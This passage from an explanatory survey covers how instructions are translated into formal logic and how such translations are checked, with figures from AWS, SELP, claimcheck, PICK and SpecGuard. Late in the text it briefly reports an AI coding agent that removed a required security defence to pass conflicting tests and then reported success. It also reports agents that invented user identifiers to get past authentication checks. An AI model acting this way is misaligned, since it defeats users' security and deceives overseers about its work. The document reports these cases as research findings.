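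For open problems, a failed proof attempt is even weaker evidence of a wrong formal statement, because a correct one would probably be hard to prove too. In the first tests on 100 open conjectures from the repository, Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and the system built around it solved none, which could mean either that the conjectures were hard or that their formal statements were false.

A quick proof is better evidence of a mistake, but it isn't conclusive. In Nguyễn's thread, Buzzard pointed out that Aristotle's proof was very short and that most interesting problems are unlikely to have very short solutions. James Hanson objected that no theorem guarantees this, and that even Fermat's Last Theorem might have an elementary three-page proof. Hanson still thought it reasonable to guess that problem 124 had been misstated. A quick proof becomes weaker evidence as provers improve, because a strong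 prover may solve a correctly stated problem quickly.

A statement that other people wrote and reviewed before anyone had a proof is better protection against a wrong formal statement. *Formal Conjectures* gives several examples from 2026. A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps, matched a statement already in the repository. OpenAI also used the repository's statement in its Lean proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. It changed only technical details such as imports and notation, so mathematicians could check the theorem's meaning without relying on a new translation by the company that had proved it.

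## Checking a translation by translating again

Few instructions get the kind of advance review that the Navier–Stokes statement had. An easier check is to translate the instruction several times, or to translate the formula back into English, and see whether the results agree. This misses an error only if the error occurs in the same way more than once, so the check's usefulness depends on how often errors repeat.

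### One policy rule and one wrong number

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a check of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, to companies whose chatbots answer questions about topics such as refunds or staff benefits. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Language models first translate the company's policy document into logical rules and a list of variables, each with a description in English. Experts can then correct the result.

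When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (what the answer asserts), using the policy's variables. A solver then checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises. The verdict is "valid" if it does, "invalid" if the conclusion's opposite follows, and "satisfiable" if neither follows.

AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example of a rule for a company that grants parental leave only after 12 months' service:

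(*isFullTime* ∧ *tenureMonths* ≤ 12) → ¬*eligibleForParentalLeave*

The same guide describes a translation error in which "2 years" becomes *tenureMonths* = 2 instead of 24. Suppose a full-time employee with two years' service asks about parental leave, and the chatbot wrongly replies that they aren't eligible. With this one rule, the check gives the following results:

| | Correct translation | Wrong translation |
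|---|---|---|
| Premises | Full-time, *tenureMonths* = 24 | Full-time, *tenureMonths* = 2 |
| Conclusion | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| Does the rule apply? | No | Yes |
| Verdict | Satisfiable | Valid |

The solver's logic is correct in both columns, but in the second it certifies a false answer and cites a real company rule as the reason. AWS warns that wrong variables or values can lead to incorrect "valid" verdicts, and advises users who get unexpected results to "Always check the translation first".

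Even a correct translation leaves out anything the policy has no variable for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The claim may pass as valid if no variable records whether a note is fake.

### Three translations and a threshold

To catch wrong assignments, three language models translate each exchange separately, and a solver compares the results by meaning. The confidence in a claim is the share of translations that imply it without contradicting its premises, since a contradiction would imply any claim. By default, all three translations must agree. If they don't, the service returns "translation ambiguous" with two competing translations and a situation in which they differ.

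If two models write *tenureMonths* = 2 and the third writes 24, the service gives no verdict on the false answer. If all three write 2, the confidence is 100 per cent and the answer passes. All three could easily make the same mistake, because they read the same variable description, and AWS traces this error to descriptions that don't explain how to convert years into months.

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 questions and answers about policy documents. They ran each one three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions:

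| | One translation | Two of three must agree | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | 317 | 191 | 169 |
| Other answers wrongly approved, of 558 | 27 | 14 | 10 |
| Soundness | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 7.8% | 6.8% | 5.6% |

The paper defines soundness as one minus the number of wrong approvals divided by the number of all decisions. With three translations, the service made ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness was 99.4 per cent. The 1,510 decisions in which it approved nothing count in its favour, and a service that never approved anything would score 100 per cent. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall, the share of correct answers that the service approves. Recall was 14.9 per cent, so the service failed to approve about six in every seven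 correct answers.

They chose this measure because companies with thousands of conversations a day want to know how likely any one request is to receive a wrong approval. The last row is more relevant to a customer who has just received an approved answer. On this benchmark, about one approval in 18 was wrong.

Requiring agreement removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. An and colleagues consider this loss acceptable in regulated industries, since the chatbot can revise an unapproved answer or pass the question to a person. In a test with six companies' policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 per cent. But the same service checked the revised answers, so some may have passed because it mistranslated them.

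Translating an answer three times can't correct an error in the policy rules, because all three translations use those rules. When An and colleagues used an airline's refund policy without expert corrections, the service wrongly approved two answers in 62 tests. Its soundness was 96.8 per cent, below the paper's target of 99. After several hours of manual corrections, it wrongly approved none, and its recall rose from 25 to 45.5 per cent. The test was small, though, and some of its cases had guided the corrections.

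### Voting on a robot's formula

A robot needs a formula before it can act, so a check that withholds most formulas is of little use. In *SELP*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues choose a formula by voting instead. A language model paraphrases each command 20 times, and a fine-tuned translator writes ten formulas for each paraphrase. The Spot library groups the 200 formulas by meaning, and the software picks one from the largest group. Voting raised the share of correct formulas from 88.4 to 98.0 per cent for drone commands and from 87.4 to 95.2 per cent for a robot arm.

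Wu and colleagues argue that majority voting can provide high confidence when a model's accuracy is above 50 per cent. This holds for a particular command if the translator usually gets that command right and its samples are independent, but a high average accuracy isn't enough. A translator that always got nine commands right and always made the same mistake on a tenth would be 90 per cent accurate, yet voting could not improve it. The gains in *SELP* suggest that many of its translator's errors differed from sample to sample.

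Several translations can also share the same error. Dai and colleagues had a model specify the list program from the first section 30 times. Eight of the specifications made the error of always accepting −1 and only five were correct, so a vote chose a wrong specification. A wrong choice would be especially harmful in *SELP*, because the software blocks every action that would violate the winning formula.

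### Guarantees over many commands

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a translator that requests help with uncertain choices. A language model builds the formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step, the software samples ten suggestions and keeps those that occur often enough. If only one remains, the software adds it to the formula. If several remain, a second model goes through the same procedure, and the software keeps only the suggestions that both models support. If more than one still remains, a person chooses.

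The cut-off for "often enough" comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. For each of 200 calibration commands, the researchers record the lowest frequency with which either model suggested the correct symbol at any step. For a target of 95 per cent, they sort these 200 frequencies from highest to lowest and use the 191st (95 per cent of 201, rounded up). If the cut-off is 0.4, the software keeps every suggestion that occurs in at least four of ten samples.

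The theorem then says that the formula will match the command with a probability of at least 95 per cent, under three conditions:

- The new command comes from the same distribution as the calibration commands.
- The sampling settings stay the same.
- The person picks the correct suggestion whenever it is among the options.

The 95 per cent is a success rate over commands drawn from that distribution, so it does not guarantee that any one formula is correct. Suppose a tenth of the commands contain "unless", and the translator gets half of these wrong and everything else right. It meets the 95 per cent rate, but a formula translated from an "unless" command is as likely to be wrong as right.

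In tests with targets of 95, 97 and 99 per cent, the success rates were 94.4, 96.8 and 99.2 per cent, and the software needed a person for at most 4 per cent of commands. Sundarsingh and colleagues then kept the old calibration but switched to other kinds of command, such as relaying messages or greeting visitors. The success rates fell to between 79.5 and 84.5 per cent. The software asked a person about only 3.5 to 6 per cent of these commands, far fewer than it failed on. (Some of the failures may have been cases where it stopped without producing a formula, which somebody would notice.)

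The guarantee also depends on how the people who prepared the calibration examples read ambiguous commands. One command tells the robot to avoid a region until it reaches a certain street "while delivering" a pass, which leaves unclear whether the delivery must wait until the robot reaches the street. Sundarsingh and colleagues assume it needn't and count the other reading as an error, so the guarantee doesn't cover a user who means that the delivery must wait.

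### Withholding doubtful formulas

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents software that withholds formulas that look unreliable instead of asking for help. To check a formula, the software translates the command five more times and measures how far the results agree. It also has a language model describe the original formula in English and compares the description with the command. It combines both results into a suspicion score and accepts the formula only if the score is below a threshold.

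The user sets a risk budget, the highest acceptable probability that a formula is both wrong and accepted. With 600 calibration examples and a budget of 10 per cent, the threshold may let through at most 59 wrong formulas, because (59 + 1)/(600 + 1) is just under 0.1. The guarantee again holds on average, for new commands like those in the calibration set.

The risk, like Amazon's soundness, is a share of all commands, including those whose formulas the software withholds. In one test, GPT-5.2 translated commands into a logic for continuous signals and got 48 per cent of them wrong. With a risk budget of 10 per cent, the software accepted 34.7 per cent of the formulas. That budget allows ten wrong acceptances per hundred commands, so up to 29 per cent of the accepted formulas could be wrong. For LTL, the translator was wrong in 50 to 65 per cent of cases, and the software accepted nothing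 at the same budget.

### Describing the formula in English

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, October 2026) tested back-translation on program contracts and mathematical theorems. One language model receives only the formal text and describes it in English. A second model, the judge, receives only this description and the original requirement, and decides whether the two mean the same thing.

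In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of a list, but the contract describes a list without its last element, so a program that removes the last element passes verification. The first model correctly describes the result as all elements except the last, and the judge reports the contradiction.

The benchmark contains 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text. The table compares claimcheck with a single model that is given both texts and the same hints about which differences matter. The figures are percentages.

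| | Dafny contracts | Lean theorem statements |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong texts detected by the single model | 92.3 | 95.9 |
| Wrong texts detected by claimcheck | 94.5 | 88.4 |
| Faithful texts accepted by the single model | 85.6 | 70.5 |
| Faithful texts accepted by claimcheck | 91.7 | 87.4 |

Most of claimcheck's improvement comes from fewer false alarms. For Lean, it missed almost three times as many wrong statements as the single model, so a team mainly worried about accepting wrong statements might do better without it. The advantage also shrank when Amster and colleagues used a stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a variant of claimcheck scoring within about a point of the single model.

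The Dafny rates would still be useful in practice. If 100 of 1,000 contracts were wrong, claimcheck would miss five or six of them and raise about 75 false alarms, and fewer than 1 per cent of the contracts it accepted would be wrong. But the researchers made the wrong texts by deliberately altering correct ones, and a translator's natural mistakes may be harder to detect.

The first model should describe the formal text without seeing the requirement. In one experiment, claimcheck detected 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the wrong texts when that model could read the requirement first, apparently because this brought its descriptions closer to the requirement.

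Back-translation can also hide an error, because English is less precise than a formula. In *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026) discuss the requirement that, after an insertion into a Java list, the value at the chosen position is the inserted element. One candidate formula compares the two values in a way that can cause an error if the inserted element is null, Java's marker for "no object". The model described this formula in English as saying that the element at that position "equals" the inserted one. The judge found no difference between this description and the requirement and gave a perfect score, but automated tests exposed the fault.

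The delivery robot's formulas have the same problem. Both ¬*c* U *k* and ¬*c* W *k* translate naturally as "stay out of the corridor until you have clearance", which hides the difference between strong and weak until. A judge comparing this sentence with the original instruction would have no reason to reject either formula.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), a paper on translating rules into logic, describes a further step in which a model translates the English description back into a formula and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If a strong until (U) comes back as a weak until (W), the solver reports a difference. But if the model always translates "until" as U, the formula comes back unchanged and the check passes, even when the user meant W.

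### Two languages that prevent copying

Dai and colleagues try to stop a model from repeating its mistakes by having it write each specification in two formal languages. For each task, their software takes ten trial specifications, cuts them into fragments in two ways, and makes each set of fragments the vocabulary of a small language. Both languages can express every trial specification, but they structure it differently, so renaming the symbols can't turn one version into the other. The model then writes ten specifications in each language. The software accepts one only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language.

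The table compares this method with voting and round trips on two sets of programming tasks. The figures are percentages, averaged over three model settings.

| | Voting | Round trip | Two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+: accepted specifications that are correct | 52 | 49 | 60 |
| HumanEval+: tasks with an accepted specification | 73 | 65 | 30 |
| LiveCodeBench: accepted specifications that are correct | 43 | 28 | 57 |
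| LiveCodeBench: tasks with an accepted specification | 49 | 52 | 9 |

A specification counts as "correct" here if it passed all the tests, by accepting the right outputs and rejecting those of known faulty programs. Even with two languages, about four in ten accepted specifications failed. The specifications were still useful for finding bugs. Those that accepted all the right outputs rejected 98.6 per cent of the faulty programs on HumanEval+ and 96.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 92.8 and 78.3 per cent for the strongest competing method.

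The low coverage is partly a strength. On LiveCodeBench, the trial specifications included a correct one for only 13 per cent of tasks. Voting accepted at least one specification for 49 per cent, so for at least a third of all tasks it accepted only wrong ones.

Dai and colleagues also directly measured how often errors coincide. When two specifications in the same language were both wrong, they had the same meaning 25.2 per cent of the time on HumanEval+ and 10.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench. With one specification from each of the two languages, the figures were 21.9 and 5.7 per cent. A second language therefore reduces shared errors, but many remain, especially on HumanEval+. Both languages come from the same trial specifications, and in most cases where the method accepted a wrong specification, none of the trials was right.

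Disagreement between the languages can also reveal an ambiguous request. In one task, the program must check whether a word or any of its rotations occurs in another word, but the instructions don't specify the result when the second word is empty. In one language, eight of ten specifications required the answer "no" in this case, while all ten in the other required "yes". Either language alone made the answer look nearly certain, and only comparing them showed that the user had to decide.

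### Five translators and one misreading

All these methods work best if errors are independent, meaning that one translator's mistake doesn't make another translator more likely to make the same one. The table shows what to expect for 100,000 commands if five translators are each wrong on 10 per cent of them. In the middle row, all five misread the same 5,000 commands in the same way and make the rest of their errors independently.

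| Errors | All five right | All five wrong | At least three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 59,049 | 1 | 856 |
| Half of them shared | 72,497 | 5,000 | 5,128 |
| All shared | 90,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the five translators make errors independently, a formula that all five produce is almost certainly right. If every error comes from a common misreading, they agree on every command, but a tenth of their formulas are wrong, just as with one translator. The translators agree more often as their errors become more similar, from 59 per cent of commands in the top row to 100 per cent in the bottom row. A developer who chose the group of translators that agreed most often could therefore choose the least useful one.

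Amazon's figures allow a rough test of whether translations fail independently. With a single translation, the service wrongly approved 27 of 558 answers, or 4.8 per cent. If three translations independently led to wrong approvals at this rate, all three would do so for about 0.01 per cent of answers, or fewer than one of the 558, but the actual number was ten. Most of these ten errors therefore probably had a cause shared by all three translations, such as a faulty policy rule, a vague variable description or a sentence that all three models misread.

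Repeated translations by one model have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-5.2's translations of a command agreed with one another, 37.5 per cent were still wrong. Some of these apparent errors may be due to faults in the benchmark, which contains 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas.

Studies of question answering have found similar patterns:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two related Llama models agreed in 97 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.
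- Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found high agreement among a model's own samples on 77 per cent of entries from a set of difficult science questions. Of those answers, 48 per cent were wrong.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

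These percentages don't carry over directly to formulas. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options, so models can easily pick the same one, while a formula can be wrong in countless ways. Dai and colleagues measured much lower coincidence rates for specifications, but the rates are still far too high to treat the errors as independent.

Combining different kinds of check helps more than combining several of the same kind. Wang and colleagues measured how often a suspicion score rates a wrong formula as more suspicious than a correct one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Three language-model judges with different methods each scored about 63 per cent, and averaging them raised this only to 66. Averaging the judge that used back-translation with the agreement among repeated translations raised it to 71. This combination still rates the correct formula as more suspicious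 in nearly three of ten comparisons. Both of its parts also depend on language models reading the same English sentence, unlike a program test or an independently observed reward.

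## Which errors can be detected: the cases compared

Program tests and independent rewards help because they add information that the translator's sentence doesn't contain. Other checks need less. In rough order of how much they need, checks can use:

1. the formula alone, which is enough to find invalid syntax, contradictions and formulas that are always true
2. the formula and a model of the system, which can show that no plan or controller exists or that a formula holds vacuously
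3. a second translation of the same sentence, by a language model or an expert
4. example runs, tests or a reward that doesn't depend on the translation
5. the user's judgement of what the sentence was meant to cover.

The table lists the main cases in this order, according to the least information that can expose each error.

| Case | Written by | Direction | Used or checked by | Result | What exposes the error |
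|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed requirement | Survey participant | Too weak | Requirement debugger | "Always true" | Formula alone |
| Delivery robot, total ban | Invented | Too strong | Planner | A plan, or none if the detour is blocked | System model: no plan |
| Delivery robot, missing G | Invented | Too weak | Planner or learner | Success, higher return | System model: vacuity test |
| Two robots in a maze | Researchers | Too weak | Synthesis tool | A controller | System model: well-separation test |
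| Supervisor with a *pending* flag | Engineers | Too weak | Synthesis tool | A controller | System model: audit of the strategy |
| Navigation output, missing F | GPT-4o | Too strong | Parser | Valid formula | Experts' translation |
| Navigation "unless" | GPT-4o | Too weak, if the experts are right | Parser | Valid formula | Experts' translation |
| Parental leave, 2 months for 2 years | Language model | Disjoint | Solver | "Valid" | A translation that disagrees |
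| Delivery robot, wrong desk | Invented | Overlapping | Planner | Success | A run the user approves |
| Car sent through intersection J | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Too strong | Learner | Unexpected reward | The true reward |
| KeyCorridor reward machine | GPT-4o | Too weak | Learner | Nearly maximum score | A test for the real goal |
| Pairs with no common factor | GPT-5.3-Codex | Too weak | Test suite | Accepts all correct pairs | Contestants' wrong answers |
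| Two trucks "in parallel" | Language model | Too weak | Synthesis tool | A plan | Watching the run |
| Erdős problem 124 | Erdős, then Lean translators | Easier than the 1996 version | Proof assistant | Proved | Knowing what Erdős meant |

Among the formulas that admit unintended behaviour, the tools in the fourth column flagged only the speed requirement, which is so weak that it admits every possible drive. Formulas that are too strong can cause visible trouble, such as a missing plan, a surprising reward or a false alarm. It makes no difference whether a person or a language model wrote the formula. People made the errors in the speed requirement, the maze and the supervisor, and the tools accepted the last two just as they accepted the language models' errors.

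Errors that look alike can need different checks. A vacuity test detects the missing G in the delivery formula. The aerospace formula, which has "eventually" instead of "in the next cycle", passes that test, so its error has to be found by comparing the formula with an expert's translation.

The table also can't show how common each kind of error is. It includes only reported errors that somebody found, and errors are easiest to find when there is a reference formula, a test suite or a true reward to compare against. So errors that only the user could recognise are probably underrepresented.

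### Why the formula and the system are not enough

Suppose a building manager and a courier both tell the delivery robot, "Go to the depot, and do not enter the corridor until you have clearance from the desk." The manager wants the robot to report to the desk on every trip, which requires the strong until: F *d* ∧ (¬*c* U *k*). The courier only wants to keep the robot out of the corridor while it has no clearance, so the weak until is correct: F *d* ∧ (¬*c* W *k*). The translator gives both the weak version.

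A program that checks this formula against a model of the building receives the same input in both cases, so it has no basis for giving different verdicts. Either verdict is wrong for one of the two people, because the formula matches what the courier meant but not what the manager meant. Giving the program the English sentence as well, or translating the sentence again, doesn't help because both people used the same words. The check needs information that differs between them, such as whether they would accept the detour, which the courier would but the manager wouldn't.

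Ordinary English often depends on such unstated information. In their teaching slides on LTL, Prasad and colleagues compare a sentence saying that a robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full with one saying that its motor is always on until it reaches its destination. The second sentence suggests that the motor then stops, while the first doesn't require the robot to leave as soon as it has charged. People know this from experience with motors and batteries, and a language model may have learned it too. But general knowledge doesn't settle every case. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a pattern that should match the countries of North America. Whether it should include the Caribbean depends on who is asking and why.

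This argument rules out certainty, but automatic checks can still find faults and reduce the error rate over many commands. The problem is greater when software builds a controller than when it checks one. Prasad and colleagues point out that verification compares a system with a separately written property, so an error in either may show up as a mismatch. Synthesis derives the system from the property, so there is nothing independent to compare the property with. When the property is wrong, they call the result "incorrect-by-construction".

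### Asking people to read the formula

When only the user knows what the sentence meant, developers could show them the formula. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can judge specifications this way. Of the 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods. Each participant received 30 pairs of a map and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for continuous signals. On the map, a blue agent had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red agents. Participants had to decide whether every route the specification allowed would win, whether some allowed routes would lose, or whether no route could satisfy the specification.

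Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer, and were usually right about valid specifications and wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that some people stopped looking once they found one winning route. Specifications that also allow losing routes permit unintended behaviour, so these participants tended to miss the same kind of error that planners and model checkers miss.

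Each specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but their accuracy didn't differ significantly between formats. Those familiar with formal methods did slightly better, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. None of the participants had experience with this game. Engineers checking a system they know well might do better, but there is little evidence either way. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, and none had tested this on people other than the authors.

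Part of the difficulty lies in the logic itself. Greenman and colleagues started their surveys of LTL users after hearing a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL to an audience that knew some of it, without anyone pointing it out. The surveys found several recurring misreadings:

| Misreading | Example | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| Implied "always" | *locked* means that the door is always locked | The door is locked in the first state |
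| Weak "until" | *on* U *arrived* allows a robot that never arrives | The robot must arrive |
| Exclusive "until" | *on* U *arrived* requires the motor to stop on arrival | The motor may keep running |
| Wrong step | In *request* → *answer*, the answer comes one step later | The answer comes in the same step |

These misreadings can hide a translator's error. Suppose a user wants the motor to stop on arrival and the translator produces *on* U *arrived*. A user who misreads "until" as exclusive will approve the formula because it seems to require what they want.

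In the round with 57 students, 23 per cent of the English explanations of formulas were wrong, about half the error rate for writing formulas. The same students judged whether particular runs satisfied a formula, and the researchers identified a misreading in 64 of 513 answers, about one in eight. The questions differed, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people find a single run easier to reason about than a whole set of runs.

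### Asking people to judge runs instead

One way to use this is to have people work through examples before they judge a specification. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this with 55 people and a similar game in *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory as the capture-the-flag study. Some participants had to draw three winning routes that the specification allowed before they could answer "valid", or one losing route before they could answer "invalid". For some, software also checked that each route satisfied the specification.

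The examples made no significant difference. Participants who drew routes were right 66 per cent of the time without the software's feedback and 67 per cent with it, compared with 62 per cent for a control group that drew none. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because this study offered only two answers. The examples probably didn't help because participants had to think of the losing route themselves. Someone who doesn't think of it can draw three winning routes and approve a specification that is too weak.

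Prasad and colleagues built a tool, PICK, that finds the revealing runs automatically. Given several candidate formulas, for instance from different language models, it looks for runs that satisfy some of them and violate others. The user accepts or rejects each run without needing to see any formula. PICK counts a vote against a candidate each time it excludes a run the user accepted or allows one the user rejected, and two such votes normally eliminate it.

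The delivery robot's five formulas show how this works. Suppose the user accepts the right-desk route and rejects both the direct route and the one past the other desk:

| Formula | Right desk (accepted) | Direct (rejected) | Other desk (rejected) | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Admits | Excludes | Excludes | 0 |
| Missing G | Admits | Admits | Admits | 2 |
| Total ban | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes | 1 |
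| Swapped arguments | Excludes | Admits | Admits | 3 |
| Wrong desk | Excludes | Excludes | Admits | 2 |

Three judgements eliminate three of the four wrong formulas. Eliminating the fourth, the total ban, takes one more run, in which the robot again enters the corridor with clearance. The detour would distinguish the strong until from the weak until, which back-translation into English could not do reliably. All of these results depend on the display showing which desk the robot visits.

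In the LTL study, 50 people recruited online, with no assumed knowledge of LTL, used PICK on three problems about a panel of coloured lights. The candidates were formulas that LTL-trained people had written in two earlier studies, including the one by Greenman and colleagues. PICK's users ended with the right formula 56 per cent of the time, compared with 43 and 44 per cent for the trained people. However, the difference was significant on only one of the three problems. The tasks also differed, because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while PICK's users chose from a list that always included the right one.

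The tool's other experiments are a fairer test because a control group chose from the same candidates by reading them. For regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, the control group was right 22 to 62 per cent of the time, depending on the problem, and people who judged examples were right 58 to 84 per cent of the time. For rules about who may access a document or a server, the control group was right 40 to 46 per cent of the time, and people who judged examples were right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. Not every difference was significant, but people who judged examples consistently did better.

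One of the regular-expression problems had no correct candidate. About two thirds of the people who judged examples eliminated every candidate, whereas 26 per cent of the control group recognised that none was right. This matters when translators share a misreading, because all their formulas may then be wrong, and a user who has eliminated every candidate at least knows that something has gone wrong.

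In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) use software that lists all formulas up to a certain size, sometimes millions, instead of relying on a translator's candidates. The software then narrows the list using the teacher's verdicts on selected runs. In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. The learner's current formula allows a run with two pickups followed by one delivery. The teacher rejects this run, and the learner switches to the right formula.

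When it compared all the remaining formulas, the learner identified all 36 target formulas in the tests. After a starting sample of ten labelled runs, it needed fewer than seven more on average. But the labels came from a program that knew the target. A person will sometimes misjudge a run, and because the learner discards every formula that disagrees with any label, one mistake could permanently remove the right formula. PICK's two-vote rule gives some protection against this, yet its users still got 44 per cent of the LTL problems wrong. Judging runs seems better than reading formulas, but it is still unreliable.

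### Proving that a request and its tests conflict

Sometimes a user's intent is already recorded in two places. A coding task, for instance, often has a description and a set of tests, and the agent's success depends on passing the tests. The tests then play the same role as a produced formula, and if they contradict the description, the agent can pass them only by disregarding it. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes an agent that, faced with such a test, removed a security defence that it had been told to preserve in the description, then reported that all tests passed.

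SpecGuard looks for these conflicts before an agent starts work:

1. A language model writes a specification in Lean from the description and the existing code, without seeing the tests.
2. The model separately translates the tests into Lean.
3. The model writes a connector, which matches each test's scenario to the inputs and outputs of the specification.
4. Lean checks a proof that the specification fails at least one test. If the proof holds, no program can satisfy both formal versions.

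Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 tasks whose tests had been altered to contradict the description. The table compares SpecGuard with a judge that took the majority of five verdicts from a language model. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol, and the figures are percentages.

| | SpecGuard | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tests: conflict found | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Altered tests: conflict missed | 8.1 | 39.8 |
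| Altered tests: no verdict | 34.9 | 0 |
| Original tests: false alarm | 6.0 | 2.3 |

The judge found slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard but marked all the remaining tasks as free of conflict. SpecGuard usually gave no verdict when it couldn't establish a conflict, so a developer can hold those tasks back for review. Holding back every task that SpecGuard doesn't clear would catch about 92 per cent of the conflicts but would also delay roughly a quarter of the sound tasks. Lean proofs supported most of the conflicts SpecGuard found and covered 51.1 per cent of all altered tasks. With another model, Claude Fable 5, the share of conflicts found rose to 72.8 per cent.

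Like every other formal verdict, the proofs apply only to the translated description and tests. When the researchers checked 60 formalisations behind successful proofs, they judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description didn't specify, so only the user could have said whether the test was wrong. SpecGuard had less success with 22 conflicts from real software projects. It found nine, eight of them with a Lean proof, missed one and gave no verdict on the other 12.

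### False assurance and traceable errors

Dantas and colleagues (2026) warn of false assurance, as when a model checker finds no violation in an unsafe plan because the formula is wrong. Their survey covers 38 studies of AI agents from 2022 to 2026, of which 15 deal mainly with verification and only eight with specification. Blocking violations may also guarantee little. In one of the studies, monitors stopped up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions by agents that carried out transactions for users, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks.

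The survey's evidence on translation is dated. It relies mainly on Planetarium's 2024 results, in which the best fine-tuned model got only 34.2 per cent of the problem files right, and newer models have done far better. The survey also gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty. But the warning doesn't depend on a particular error rate. A better translator produces fewer false "no violation" results, but it may also make users less likely to question them.

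The case for explicit formulas is that people and software can inspect them. Researchers who translate instructions for planners rely on this when they build repair loops. In the delivery problem, for example, the planner's failure helped the model identify a missing road. Aerospace engineers who saw diagrams of 13 faulty translations corrected all of them within ten minutes. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 99 of SpecGuard's incorrect verdicts and traced 69 per cent to the connector, 20 per cent to the specification, 8 per cent to the translated tests and none to Lean's proof checking. A robot that goes straight from an instruction to actions offers nothing comparable to inspect.

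In all of these examples, however, something had already revealed an error. The planner had failed, the evaluation had identified the faulty translations, and Biyani and Dvijotham knew which tests they had altered. A formula that is too weak often produces no such signal, and the capture-the-flag study suggests that people are unlikely to notice the problem by reading the formula. An explicit formula therefore makes repair easier, but it helps with detection mainly when software uses it to run a vacuity test or find a revealing run. For the delivery formula with the missing G, the user would learn nothing useful from the word "verified", but would see the mistake in a picture of a permitted route that goes through the corridor without stopping at the desk.
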